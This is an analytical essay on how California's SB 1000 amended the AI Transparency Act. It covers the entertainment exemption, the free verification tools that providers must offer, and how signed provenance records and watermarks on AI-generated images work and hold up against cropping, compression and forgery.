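Signing also requires continuing work. *Why C2PA signing requires more than an SDK* (Shanley, 2026) lists certificate renewals, key protection, monitoring and changes to the standard, which a free software kit doesn't handle. Eoin Shanley wrote the post for DigiCert, which sells a service that does this work, so it is partly an advertisement. Grove also has something to sell, but conceded that conformance testing adds costs that small teams find hard to bear. The work they describe can still be real despite their commercial interests.

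Large companies had more time to prepare. In August 2024, TechNet and its allies moved from opposing SB 942 to neutral. In *SB 942 AI Transparency Act Removing Opposition* (2024), TechNet still predicted that the bill's standards would "require significant investment and in some cases innovation", but took some comfort from the delayed start. A trade group has reason to make costs sound high, and SSL.com's free certificates came later. But TechNet was describing a law that covered only companies with more than a million users and gave them more than a year to prepare.

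Becker was therefore probably right that marking need not cost much, at least for a company that signs its own records. But his comparison with model development left out the founders' time, a two-person company's scarcest resource. The Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis also left it out. The analysis noted that the wider definition could bring more lawsuits and estimated that staffing an eight-hour court day costs the state about $10,500.

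### The entertainment exemption

SB 942 exempted some entertainment products to address concerns from the video game industry, according to the Assembly committee's staff, but the exemption's wording went well beyond games. Amendments to SB 1000 changed the exemption several times before the bill passed.

| Version | What was exempt |
|---|---|
| SB 942, 2024 | Products providing exclusively non-user-generated video game, television, streaming, movie or interactive experiences |
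| SB 1000, February 9, 2026 | Exclusively non-user-generated video game systems that cannot produce highly realistic videos or images |
| March 26 | The same, but only images "that a reasonable person could confuse with reality" count as too realistic |
| June 9 | SB 942's wording again |
| August 21, the final text | Products providing exclusively non-user-generated video games |

The drafts changed so quickly that the Assembly committee's analysis for the June 16 hearing was partly out of date. Staff quoted the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy's praise for removing "interactive experiences", but Becker had put the term back a week earlier.

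The shorter list affects film studios less than it might seem, because the Act applies to people who produce AI systems for public use, not to people who use AI to make films. A studio is not a covered provider if its artists generate a burning city with another company's software, or if it builds its own effects generator and keeps it in-house. The company behind a publicly available generator must mark the footage, but the Act doesn't require the studio to preserve that mark in the finished film.

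The change matters more when a studio or streaming service gives its audience an image generator. Suppose a streaming service lets subscribers put their own faces into a scene and share the clip. The service has to mark the clip. If it had more than a million users, it probably had to do so in August as well, because the old exemption covered only services whose content was "exclusively non-user-generated".

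An interactive film that generates new scenes as the viewer makes choices is a clearer example of what changed. The old exemption probably covered such a film if viewers couldn't write or upload anything. The producer now has to mark the scenes, unless it can persuade a court that the film is a video game. SB 1000 does not define "videogame", and an interactive film is a borderline case.

Games themselves keep the exemption however realistic they look. A war game can generate scenes that would pass as news footage and leave them unmarked, which the February and March drafts would have prevented. The word "exclusively" still limits what a publisher can add. A game that lets players generate portraits of their own characters may no longer qualify. If it doesn't, the publisher would have to mark the portraits, and since September 30 that applies even to a publisher with a few hundred players.

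## A provider's free tool for checking its own content

Section 22757.2 of the Act requires every covered provider, whatever its size, to offer a disclosure verification tool so that people can read the marks in its content. SB 1000 kept most of the old "AI detection tool" requirements but changed the rules on privacy, access and third-party tools.

### What the tool has to do

The tool must be free and let people assess whether a file came from the provider's own system, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy. A tool that misses one marked picture in ten isn't automatically unlawful, although one that misses most of them would hardly let people make that assessment.

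The exception for minor modifications applies to the tool as well as the mark. If someone asks an AI system only to crop a holiday photo, the tool need not report that the system edited it. The exception doesn't apply when the system creates a picture and a person crops it afterwards, so the tool should still let people find out that the system created it.

Users must be able to "upload content or provide a uniform resource locator", meaning a web address. The "or" could leave the choice to the user, in which case the tool must accept both, or to the provider, in which case one is enough. The first reading fits the sentence better, because it describes what the user may do. The difference matters to someone who sees a suspicious video on a website that doesn't allow downloads.

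Other software must also be able to call the tool, for instance through an application programming interface (API). A newspaper could then connect its photo software to the tool and check incoming pictures without opening the provider's website.

The tool must show "any" system provenance data "detected in the content", according to the wording in CalMatters, so the requirement is not limited to the provider's own marks. But a tool detects only the marks it checks for, so in practice each provider decides how much its tool reports about other companies' systems.

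The provider must also collect feedback on how well the tool works and take relevant feedback into account when trying to improve it.

### Three tools in late 2026

On October 7, 2026, a week after Newsom signed SB 1000, Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. SynthID is an invisible watermark that Google's AI laboratory developed and other companies have adopted. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao as partners whose content the detector can recognize, with Apple to follow. Rijo (2026) went through the detector's terms and its answers to common questions in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*.

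OpenAI has a public page for checking whether a file came from its own systems. Its developer guide, *Content provenance*, covers the API version. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech, describes its checker in *Audio detector*.

The table compares the three tools with the Act. "Not stated" means the documentation doesn't mention the feature, though the tool may still have it.

| Requirement | Google's SynthID Detector | OpenAI's page and API | ElevenLabs' Audio Detector |
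|---|---|---|---|
| Free | No charge mentioned | Yes, within usage limits | Yes |
| Publicly accessible | Only with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account; daily limits | Page: sign-in not stated. API: needs a key | Only with an ElevenLabs account |
| Images, video and audio | All three | Images and audio, but not video | Audio |
| Accepts an upload | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts a web address | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
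| Other software can call it | Not stated; terms ban bulk checks by software | Yes | Not stated |
| What a positive result contains | That a watermark is present and, for video and audio, in which segments | From a signed record: the issuer and, if available, the model and time. From a watermark: sometimes only that it is present | That ElevenLabs generated the audio |
| Treatment of uploads | Deleted after the check, but a fingerprint of the file stays for 24 hours | Not stored unless the law requires it | Not stated |
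| Collects feedback | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

On this evidence, none of the three clearly meets every requirement. EBU Spotlight (2026), a European Broadcasting Union comparison of such tools, reports that Meta's checker already accepts public web addresses as well as uploads, so the lack of support for web addresses is probably the easiest gap to close.

Google's sign-in requirement is a bigger problem. Providers may not demand personal information that compliance doesn't strictly require, and this ban covers the checking tool as well as the generator. In *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, Simons (2026) asked Google whether people could check a file without logging in. A Google representative answered that they could use only a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Software can look for a watermark without knowing who uploaded the file, so the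 account doesn't seem strictly necessary.

Google also checks for its own marks in its Gemini chatbot, in Search and in the Chrome browser, so it might reply that it relies on one of those tools to comply. Gemini wouldn't solve the problem, because its check is also limited to signed-in users, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*.

ElevenLabs offers an older tool, the AI Speech Classifier, without a login. But ElevenLabs explains on a help page that the classifier works only on audio from its older speech models. People without an account therefore can't check audio from the newer models, which they're more likely to encounter.

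OpenAI's lack of a tool for checking video may matter less over time, because the company has discontinued its video generator, Sora. EBU Spotlight found journalists trying to work around this lack by checking screenshots from OpenAI videos instead. The Act doesn't specify whether a provider must offer the public a tool for checking content from a system it has shut down.

### Limits on access

A checking tool can also help a forger. Suppose someone has made a fake picture of a mayor taking a bribe and wants to remove the watermark. The forger blurs the picture slightly and uploads it to the checker, which still finds the mark. The forger then adds some noise, tries again, and keeps making changes until the checker finds nothing. With unlimited automatic checks, a program could try thousands of small changes and keep the one that removes the mark with the least visible damage.

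SB 942 let a provider limit access to its tool only because of demonstrable risks to the security or integrity of its AI system. A forger's experiments with the tool don't obviously endanger that system. SB 1000 added a reason that fits such experiments better, preventing "misuse of the tool for malicious purposes". Any limit must still be reasonable.

OpenAI and Google both have limits of this kind. OpenAI strictly limits how often software can call its API and forbids repeated queries aimed at removing or evading a watermark. In Gemini, Google allows about ten checks each for images, video and audio in any 24 hours. That is enough for a parent with one suspicious picture, but a fact-checking desk could use up its checks in the first hour of election day.

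OpenAI lets newsrooms, fact-checkers and researchers apply for higher limits, but its program excludes commercial fraud prevention. A bank checking voice messages from customers therefore has to stay within the ordinary limits, even though its purpose isn't malicious. OpenAI would have to argue that a low limit for everyone is a reasonable way to stop forgers, and that the Act doesn't require it to make exceptions. That argument seems fair if the ordinary limit is high enough for normal use, but weak if it is only a handful of files.

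The Act's permission to limit access to prevent misuse may also be Google's best defense of its login requirement. Accounts make it easier to notice when one person uploads 300 slightly different versions of the same picture. But this permission and the Act's ban on demanding extra personal information are in separate subdivisions, and neither refers to the other. A court would have to decide whether a provider can require everyone to have an account to catch a few forgers when it could slow down suspicious traffic without accounts.

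### Names in the results

The tool normally may not show personal information that it finds in a file. The Act uses the definition of personal information from California's consumer privacy law, which covers information that someone could reasonably link to a particular person or household, such as a name or an email address.

Under SB 942 the ban had no exception for consent. SB 1000 lets people choose to be named. Suppose an illustrator uses an AI system to color her drawings and wants the checking tool to show her name. She must expressly consent to including it, after the provider gives her a notice in two parts:

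- what personal information the tool may show;
- that once the information is in the file's provenance data and she exports the file, it becomes part of the file's permanent digital footprint, and nobody can retract it from copies already in circulation.

The consent must come from "the user to whom the personal information pertains". The illustrator can therefore agree to show her own name, but not the name of the child who posed for the drawing. If the child has never used the system, the Act provides no way to get valid consent to show the child's name.

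If someone runs the illustrator's picture through another provider's checker, that provider has no obvious way to know whether she received the notice. It could trust the first provider, but hiding her name would be more cautious, and that would defeat the purpose of her consent.

SB 1000 may also have created a small conflict for people who work alone. Under the old rules, a tool did not have to hide personal data inside a digital signature. SB 1000 deleted that exclusion along with the definition that contained it. A hobbyist who publishes an image generator must put the provider's name in every mark, and that name may be the hobbyist's own. The tool would then have to show the name as provenance data and withhold it as personal information. Presumably the hobbyist can consent to showing it, though this would mean giving notice to themselves, which the Legislature is unlikely to have foreseen.

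### TechNet's objection about data

A provider may not collect, use, keep, sell or share personal information about the tool's users, or from the files they check, "beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with this chapter". The only exception is for contacting users who have agreed to be contacted.

TechNet argued in a June letter to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that this goes too far. It wrote that the bill restricts "limited operational data needed to maintain and improve disclosure tools" and relies too heavily on user feedback. The concern is reasonable, since most people who get a wrong answer from a checker won't know it's wrong and so won't report it. A provider could learn more by studying the files.

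But the limit covers only personal information, so a provider can still count how many checks fail and for which file types. The old text also generally barred providers from keeping submitted content longer than necessary, as TechInformed noted in August, but SB 1000 removed that general rule. If someone uploads a picture of an empty beach, the provider can apparently remove the uploader's details, keep the picture and work out why the tool failed to detect the provider's mark. A picture of a recognizable person may itself be personal information, so the limit could still apply to it.

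Providers can also make their own test files, which contain no personal information unless the provider adds it. They can crop, compress and photograph these files freely. Because the duty to consider feedback is in the same chapter, a provider could also argue that the data it needs to follow up a complaint is strictly necessary for compliance.

TechNet's point is stronger for misuse than for accuracy. A provider has to keep some information about an uploader, at least for a while, to recognize the forger with 300 versions of one picture. Yet the Act permits limits on misuse without requiring them, so on a strict reading the data needed to enforce them isn't necessary for compliance. A court would probably avoid a reading that makes the permission useless. The Legislature could have settled the question with a short exception for security data, but it left the wording unchanged.

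### A Google picture in OpenAI's checker

Suppose someone uses Gemini to make a picture of a collapsed bridge. The file carries Google's SynthID watermark and a Content Credential issued by Google. A reporter suspects the picture came from ChatGPT and checks it with OpenAI's tool.

1. The tool finds the Content Credential. Because Google issued it, the outcome is "not detected", which here means that the tool found no credential from OpenAI. The full result from the API can still name Google as the issuer.
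2. The tool looks for a SynthID watermark. OpenAI's checker recognizes only the SynthID marks that OpenAI's own tools make, as Simons reports, so this outcome is also "not detected".
3. The reporter now has two negative outcomes for a picture that AI made from start to finish.

A reporter who reads the whole result may notice Google's name and try Google's tool next. But if a messaging app removed the picture's Content Credential, the result won't show Google's name. The SynthID Detector would help here because it recognizes marks from both companies.

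OpenAI's tool probably complies with the Act in this example, because it only has to assess whether OpenAI's system made the picture, and its answer is correct. It would be less likely to comply if it detected Google's name in the file and didn't show it, since the Act requires the tool to output any system provenance data it detects.

One company's tool may not be able to read another's watermarks even when both use the same technology. ElevenLabs also uses SynthID, but Google's checks in Gemini, Search and Chrome can't yet detect ElevenLabs' watermarks, according to ElevenLabs' *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated by ElevenLabs?*

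A negative result would be only weak evidence that no AI made a file, even if each tool worked perfectly on its own company's files. If AI made 500 of 1,000 suspicious pictures, and 100 of those came from one provider, that provider's perfect tool would flag its 100 pictures and return "not detected" for the other 900. AI made 400 of those 900, so a negative result lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made only from 50% to 44%.

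Existing tools also miss some files that their own company's AI made. OpenAI's help page gives several reasons: the file may predate marking or come from a model that doesn't add marks, someone may have stripped its metadata, or editing may have weakened its watermark. A short audio clip may not contain enough sound for a reliable check.

Google's help page for Gemini is less careful on this point. It says that if the check finds no SynthID watermark, the image or video "wasn't created or edited by Google AI", though it later says that a watermark may become undetectable after many alterations. The SynthID Detector's guidance is better. According to Rijo, it says that a negative result doesn't entirely rule out AI, and advises people to collect more than one piece of evidence before making a decision.

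### How well the tools work

The broadest test so far came soon after the old rules took effect in August 2026. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports the publication's survey with the human rights group WITNESS. They chose 13 companies that appeared to exceed the million-user threshold, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and ElevenLabs, and ran 243 tests. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public tool. Among the rest, only one company's tool recognized every image from its own generator.

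The second finding may be less serious than it sounds, because a tool that missed a single image would have failed this standard. The first is more serious. In August the Act did not expressly allow companies to rely on another company's tool, so the seven companies were probably breaking the law if the Act covered them. Since September 30, some of them may be able to comply by sending users to a suitable tool elsewhere.

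Reuters ran a narrower test in July, after Meta released a preview of its checker together with an image generator called Muse Image. Reuters generated 40 images, and GDN Online reported that Meta's tool verified all of them but failed on 55% after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size. With only 40 images, the true failure rate for such crops could plausibly be from about 40% to 70%.

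Meta had advertised that the tool could recognize its images even after cropping, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI detector can't catch its own cropped fakes*. The company told Reuters that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. Removing half or more of a picture is heavy cropping, but people often do it, for instance to cut one face out of a group. The Act's exception for minor modifications doesn't excuse these misses, because Meta's system had created the whole picture.

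Google's published figures are much better. Rijo cites a 2025 paper in which DeepMind's researchers tested a version of the image watermark meant for partners. Their detector found 99.72% of the marked images under the most damaging edits in the test, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of unmarked ones. The next best method found 83.37%. These are Google's own results for the partner version, and they don't directly measure the public detector. EBU Spotlight saw Google's check miss an AI-made image after someone photographed it on a screen, so failures happen, but this case doesn't show how often.

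ElevenLabs reports that its classifier has 99% precision and 80% recall on unedited audio. This means that 99% of the clips it flags are from ElevenLabs, and that it finds 80% of the ElevenLabs clips it is given. The precision depends on what share of the clips tested come from ElevenLabs. If half the clips in the company's test were its own, the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.8% of the others. Now suppose the public uploads 10,000 clips, of which only 100 are from ElevenLabs. At the same rates, the classifier would correctly flag 80 of those and wrongly flag about 80 of the other 9,900, so about half of the clips it flagged would not be from ElevenLabs.

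This also affects the newer Audio Detector, which falls back on the classifier when it finds no watermark. The detector returns a positive result if either method does, so a positive result may be a statistical guess. ElevenLabs could fix this by telling users which method produced a positive result.

### Relying on someone else's tool

SB 1000 lets a provider send users to a third party's tool instead of running its own, on three conditions. The tool must comply with section 22757.2. It must be compatible with the marks in the provider's content. The interface of the provider's AI system must give users clear and conspicuous access to the tool.

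The two founders of the children's-book company might like this option because they have no time to run a public service. They can easily meet the last condition by putting a "Check a picture" button next to the download button. A teacher who receives one of the pictures by email may never see that button, but the Act doesn't require a link anywhere else.

Finding a compatible tool is harder. The SynthID Detector reads only watermarks from Google and its partners, and OpenAI's tool returns "not detected" for other companies' records. Gemini can read Content Credentials from many companies, but it may not accept records from products that aren't on C2PA's approved list. The founders may have to wait a long time for their product to be added to that list.

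A public checker that reads Content Credentials from any signer would suit the founders best. If they sign their pictures in the standard format, such a tool should read the company's name from the record, even if it doesn't list the company as a trusted signer. It might not read a separate watermark, so the founders may need another tool if they add one.

The founders would still have to confirm that the checker complies with the rest of the section, including the rules on APIs, feedback and personal data. They can test some of this, but they can't see what the operator does with uploaded files. They also bear the risk that the operator will change the tool later. If it starts to require an account, the tool may no longer comply, and the founders could owe $5,000 a day. A large company that relies on the SynthID Detector runs the same risk while the detector's login requirement is in doubt.

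The founders may therefore do better to build a simple checking page from the Content Authenticity Initiative's free software. That would take some work, especially on the API, but they would control the privacy settings and know when something changed. They could also link to a public checker in case their own page goes down.

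## One AI-made image and its latent disclosure

On November 12, 2026, someone asks an image generator made by Heron, an imaginary company, for a picture of a ferry on fire off Sausalito. The user crops the picture and sends it to a friend, who uses an AI photo editor from Brushwork, another imaginary company, to add a helicopter. A third person takes a screenshot and forwards it through a messaging app, which compresses the file.

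Section 22757.3(a) requires Heron to mark the picture when its system creates it, and Brushwork to mark it when its system adds the helicopter. The three people have no duties under the Act and don't have to preserve the marks, so the marks have to be durable enough to survive what people ordinarily do with pictures.

### What Heron's mark must contain

The latent disclosure must convey five facts. The wording, which CalMatters reproduces, leaves some room in most of them.

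| Required fact | Heron's entry | Where the wording leaves room |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the provider | Heron | Little |
| Name and version information of the system | Heron Image, October 2026 release | The old text required a version "number"; a release date will now probably do |
| Time and date of creation or alteration | November 12, 2026, 19:42 | The Act specifies no time zone |
| Unique identifier | A string of letters and digits | It could identify the picture, the file or the request |
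| Whether the system created or altered the content | Created | A picture that the system builds on a user's pencil sketch could be either |

SB 1000 adds the requirement to disclose "whether the GenAI system created or altered the content." This is best read as requiring the mark to show which of the two happened. It could also be read literally as a yes-or-no question, but the answer would always be yes, because only created or altered content needs a mark. From 2029, the mark must also disclose whether the system is mainly assistive. It never has to include the user's name or prompt.

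Heron can put the facts in the file or have the file link to them on "a permanent internet website". A young company can't easily guarantee that a site will be permanent. If Heron closes and its site disappears, the links in its old pictures will stop working, and the Act doesn't require anyone to take over the site.

### How a signed record works

Heron attaches a Content Credential, the signed record that C2PA's standard describes. The process has five steps:

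1. Heron's software runs the picture through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different string.
2. The software writes a statement that contains the five facts and the hash.
3. It signs the statement with a private key, a secret number that only Heron has.
4. It attaches the statement, the signature and Heron's certificate to the file. C2PA uses X.509 certificates, as Microsoft notes, the same general type that secures websites. The certificate links Heron's name to a public key, with which anyone can test the signature.
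5. A checking tool later calculates the hash again and compares it with the one in the statement. It also tests the signature and looks up whether it trusts the issuer of the certificate.

Repainting part of the picture makes the two hashes differ, and changing the date in the statement makes the signature fail. A forger could replace the whole record but wouldn't have a certificate in Heron's name from a trusted issuer.

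The signature proves who made the statement and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the statement is true, because Heron could sign the wrong date. TechInformed noted in August that C2PA makes provenance information tamper-evident, but people can still remove it from the picture.

### How a watermark works, and how often chance produces one

Heron also adds a watermark that carries a string of 32 bits (ones and zeros). An encoder writes the string by making tiny changes across the pixels, and a decoder reads it back. The decoder returns 32 bits from any picture, even one without a watermark, so Heron's tool compares them with Heron's own string. Because compression can flip a few bits of a genuine watermark, the tool reports a watermark if at least 28 of the 32 match.

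On an unmarked photograph, each bit should match about half the time. Of the 4,294,967,296 possible 32-bit strings, 35,960 match Heron's in exactly 28 places, 4,960 in 29, 496 in 30, 32 in 31 and one in all 32. These 41,449 strings would pass, so about one in 103,600 unmarked photographs passes by chance. If people upload a million unmarked photographs a day, the tool will wrongly flag about ten of them.

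With a stricter threshold, the tool makes fewer of these errors but misses more marked pictures. If compression flips each bit of a genuine mark with a probability of 5%, the tool finds about 98% of marked pictures at a threshold of 28 but only 79% at a threshold of 30. At 30, it wrongly flags about one in 8.1 million unmarked pictures.

All these figures assume the bits are independent. A large patch of plain sky might push several bits the same way, which could make the true error rate higher.

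In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni of Original Pictures Technologies tested 25 configurations of image watermarks on 85 pictures and measured false alarms. TrustMark, a free watermarking program, includes a detector that looks for any valid code instead of a particular one. It falsely detected a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of the unmarked pictures, depending on the version of TrustMark. The researchers recommend testing for the expected code, and they set the threshold so that chance would produce a match at most once in a million tries. For a 32-bit mark, that requires at least 30 matching bits.

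A 32-bit watermark is too short to also serve as the unique identifier, which would require a different string for every picture. Once Heron had made a million pictures, its tool would have to compare each upload with a million strings, and at a threshold of 28 an unmarked photograph would match about ten of them by chance. Large companies would also run out of strings. Google reported in May 2026 that its SynthID watermark was on more than 100 billion items, according to *Dream machine* (2026). With 32 bits, about 23 items would have to share each string. Longer codes avoid these problems, and several of the watermarks that Kazempourradi and colleagues tested carry 100 or 256 bits.

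### What the crop does to both marks

The user crops the ferry picture to half its width and half its height, leaving a quarter of the image. The Act requires nothing at this step, because a person using ordinary software isn't a covered provider.

Cropping the image changes its hash, so the signed record no longer matches it. Some photo programs would delete the record, while others would leave it in the file, where it would fail verification. A program that supports C2PA could add a signed entry for the crop and keep the earlier history.

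The watermark may not survive either. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested this same crop on every version of TrustMark and on another program, Video Seal, and the share of correct bits fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Their test pictures were mostly photographs, but the result probably applies to AI images too, because these programs add the watermark after the picture is made.

### The eight minor modifications

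Cropping is one of the Act's eight minor modifications, so it would need no new mark even if the user had done it with Brushwork's AI editor. The left column of this table lists all eight, and the right column lists edits that probably fall just outside them, judging by the Act's wording alone.

| Minor modification | A nearby edit that probably needs a mark |
|---|---|
| Change to brightness, contrast or color | Relighting a face from a different side |
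| Sharpening | Blurring the background |
| Saturating | Replacing a gray sky with a blue one |
| File resizing | Extending the picture beyond its original edges |
| Scaling | Making one person in a group taller |
| Cropping | Straightening a tilted horizon |
| File format conversion | Turning a still picture into a video |
| Denoising and removal of background noise in audio | Removing one speaker from a conversation |

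If the user had asked Heron's own system to crop the image, the exception wouldn't help, because Heron's system would still have created the resulting picture.

According to the Senate privacy committee's April analysis, CITED, a conditional supporter of the bill, accepted excluding small edits but found the descriptions of them ambiguous. The later amendments left several of the terms vague.

The Act exempts "scaling" without distinguishing traditional software from AI upscalers. Traditional software enlarges a picture by averaging neighboring pixels. An AI upscaler invents plausible detail, so a blurred license plate can come out sharp and readable but wrong. The exemption for "denoising" is ambiguous because the words "in audio" may apply to the whole phrase or only to the removal of background noise. If they apply to the whole phrase, denoising is exempt only in audio, and an AI tool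 that cleans up a grainy night photograph has to mark it.

More precise terms would help with these cases, but the list would still classify edits by technique and ignore their effect on the viewer, which is its main weakness. An AI tool that straightens a horizon probably has to mark the photograph, while one that darkens a politician's skin probably doesn't, because that is a change to color. Cropping can mislead too, since cutting a "training exercise" banner out of a real photograph can make a fire drill look like a fire. The Legislature could have asked whether an edit changes what the picture appears to show. That test would have caught more deception, but software can't apply it reliably, whereas a program can always determine whether it has cropped a file.

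### The AI edit adds a second mark

Adding a helicopter is clearly more than a minor modification, so Brushwork must add its own name, its system's name and version, the time, an identifier and the fact that its system altered the picture.

But section 22757.3(a) doesn't require Brushwork to keep any mark that Heron left. If Brushwork replaces Heron's record with its own, people who check the picture will learn that AI altered it and may assume the burning ferry is real. Brushwork can avoid this by extending Heron's C2PA record, but *Dream machine* points out that the chain breaks if the file passes through a tool that doesn't support the format.

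A truthful record can also mislead people about a real photograph. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a report from Microsoft Research, examines this risk among others. Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026) describes one of the report's scenarios. An attacker takes a genuine photo, makes a small AI edit and attaches a record that accurately reports the use of AI. Viewers may then dismiss the whole photo as fake. SB 1000 helps a little, because the mark has to distinguish "altered" from "created". It would help more if the mark also had to show how much of the picture had changed.

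### After the screenshot and the compression

A screenshot is a new file made from the pixels on the screen, so it lacks the original's metadata, including both signed records. The messaging app then compresses the file, which changes the pixels slightly.

Brushwork's watermark has a fair chance of surviving, because Brushwork added it after the crop. Kazempourradi and colleagues compressed their test pictures at a common setting. PixelSeal, the watermark with the best overall balance in their tests, kept 98.8% of its bits. Every picture still passed a check for the expected code, but all 256 bits were correct in only 31.8% of them. TrustMark carries extra bits for correcting errors, and at its default strength its complete code was readable in every picture.

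The difference matters because a tool that only checks whether Brushwork's code is present can work with some wrong bits, while one that uses the code to look up one picture among millions usually needs the complete code.

These tests covered ordinary handling, and a determined attacker can do more damage. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that a known class of attack removes invisible watermarks from pixels. Messaging apps may also treat pictures differently from one another, so *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) advises companies that use these systems to test whether marks survive routine compression, cropping and messaging.

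### From a watermark back to the lost record

If Brushwork kept a copy of the record that the screenshot removed, it can recover it through the surviving watermark. Its tool reads the identifier in the watermark, finds the stored record, and checks the record's signature as usual. If Brushwork preserved Heron's entry, the user sees that Heron's system created the picture and Brushwork's system altered it.

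C2PA calls a hash a "hard binding" and a watermark used in this way a "soft binding". Its standard doesn't allow a soft binding to replace a hard one. The recovered record shows where the picture came from, but the screenshot doesn't match the stored hash, so the record can't prove that nobody changed the picture afterwards. A person would have to compare the two pictures to check. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* stresses that recovered marks also don't settle whether the event happened. Still, marks showing that a picture of a ferry fire is wholly AI-made strongly suggest that the fire didn't happen.

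A fingerprint is another soft binding. A company calculates it from the picture's general appearance and stores it in a database, without changing the picture. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint changes only a little when someone compresses or resizes the file, so it is useful when a watermark is missing. However, any search could wrongly match a similar picture.

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested fingerprints against a database of 98,985 images, with a false-match rate of one per ten million comparisons. DINOv2, the best method that a company could freely use commercially, identified 65.0% of edited copies. The best method overall identified 75.5%, but its developers had trained it on data licensed only for noncommercial use.

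The researchers also put watermarked product photographs through the same edits, which ranged from light compression to severe crops. The watermark or a fingerprint identified 69% of the edited copies. Adding a watermark changed one common fingerprint, the ISCC code, so much that 62.0% of images no longer matched their earlier fingerprints. A company that uses both methods should probably calculate this fingerprint after adding the watermark.

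A fingerprint alone probably wouldn't satisfy the Act. Heron must "include" a disclosure in the picture, and calculating a fingerprint puts nothing there.

### "Extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with"

The mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". Nobody can change Heron's signed record without detection unless they have Heron's private key, but anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot of the image. A good watermark is harder to remove, but it can be easier to copy onto another picture.

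"Remove or tamper with" is better read as requiring a mark that is both hard to remove and hard to tamper with, just as a bag that is "difficult to open or tear" resists both. A provider that uses only signed records might argue that the "or" lets it choose, so a mark that is hard to tamper with is enough. But a durability rule would mean little if taking a screenshot could remove the mark.

The provider's better argument is technical feasibility. Since SB 1000, the whole marking duty applies only as far as is technically feasible. That limit now also covers the requirements that the provider's tool can detect the mark and that the mark follows industry standards, neither of which had such a limit in the earlier text of the Act.

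Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this change a clarification in June, and the law firm Morrison Foerster listed the duty to mark content "to the extent technically feasible" among the provisions that remain unchanged. That fairly describes how most companies will experience the change, but the old duty to include some mark had no feasibility limit.

The words "to the extent" suggest that a provider must do as much as it can, and can't skip the mark just because no mark is perfect. If no watermark could survive a severe crop, Heron would still need one that survives milder edits. It would also have to show that better marks weren't workable, which is harder than showing that its own mark failed. For still images, a company that attaches only a signed record is in a weak position, because watermarking programs are free and several produce marks that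 survive compression well.

A visible QR code linking to the five facts probably would not satisfy the duty, even though the Act no longer defines "latent", because the word ordinarily means hidden. Removing the definition may matter more for borderline designs, such as a faint pattern that a careful viewer can see. A court would previously have had to decide whether an ordinary person could easily perceive the pattern, but the Act no longer provides a test.

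### Whether a private watermark is enough

Heron might prefer to skip the signed record and use only a secret watermark that its own tool can read. In its findings, the Legislature calls for legislation to be "adaptive and technologically agnostic", so using a watermark alone isn't automatically unlawful.

The watermark would have to convey all five facts, however, so one that means only "Heron made this" would not be enough. Heron could put an identifier in the watermark and use it to retrieve a page with the rest. For this to comply, a court would have to accept that an identifier that works only in Heron's tool is a "link".

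The requirement to be "compliant or interoperable with widely recognized industry standards" is the bigger obstacle. A mark that no other company's software can read isn't interoperable in the usual sense. Heron could answer that C2PA recognizes watermarks. In September 2026, Kazempourradi and colleagues counted 53 methods on C2PA's list of soft bindings, 44 of them watermarks. But being listed doesn't necessarily give other companies the means to read a watermark. Heron's case would be much stronger if its watermark led to a signed record in C2PA's format, but then it would no longer be relying on the watermark alone.

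SB 1000 made a similar change to the definition of provenance data. The old definition covered data in a file or its metadata that served to verify the file's authenticity, origin or history. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) adopted that definition for its study of 43 bills and laws because most of them used the term in much the same way. SB 1000 narrowed the definition by requiring a standard format. It also broadened the definition by no longer requiring the information to be in the file, so a record that Brushwork keeps on a server can now qualify.

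The marking duty doesn't refer to provenance data, so Heron doesn't violate it merely because a secret watermark falls outside the definition. But a checking tool is only required to display the system provenance data it detects, so Heron's tool could report a secret watermark without showing the version or the time. Large platforms could also ignore the watermark, a gap that Becker wanted SB 1000 to close.

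Microsoft's researchers reached a similar view on technical grounds. They modeled 60 combinations of signed records, watermarks and fingerprints under realistic attacks, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*. Only 20 achieved what they call high-confidence authentication, which required either a signed record that matched the content or a watermark that led to such a record in outside storage. The European Union's code of practice requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026). California's Legislature didn't write the same rule, so a provider may still try to justify using a single mark. For images, a secret watermark without a public record probably isn't enough.

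### Forged marks

An image can also carry the watermark of a company that didn't make it. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) showed that an attacker can forge a watermark from a single watermarked image. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) studied watermarks that a generator adds while making an image. In a wide range of tests, its attacks caused images to be falsely attributed to a company, without access to the company's model.

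These results make a positive watermark check weaker evidence than the one-in-103,600 figure suggests, because that figure covers only accidental matches, not deliberate forgeries. If someone copies Heron's watermark onto a real photograph of a ferry fire, Heron's tool may report that Heron's system made the photograph.

A link to a signed record gives some protection against copied watermarks. If a watermark copied from a picture of a cat contains that picture's identifier, the tool will retrieve the picture's record, and a thumbnail in that record would show that the watermark came from a different image. A watermark that contains only Heron's name doesn't allow this comparison.

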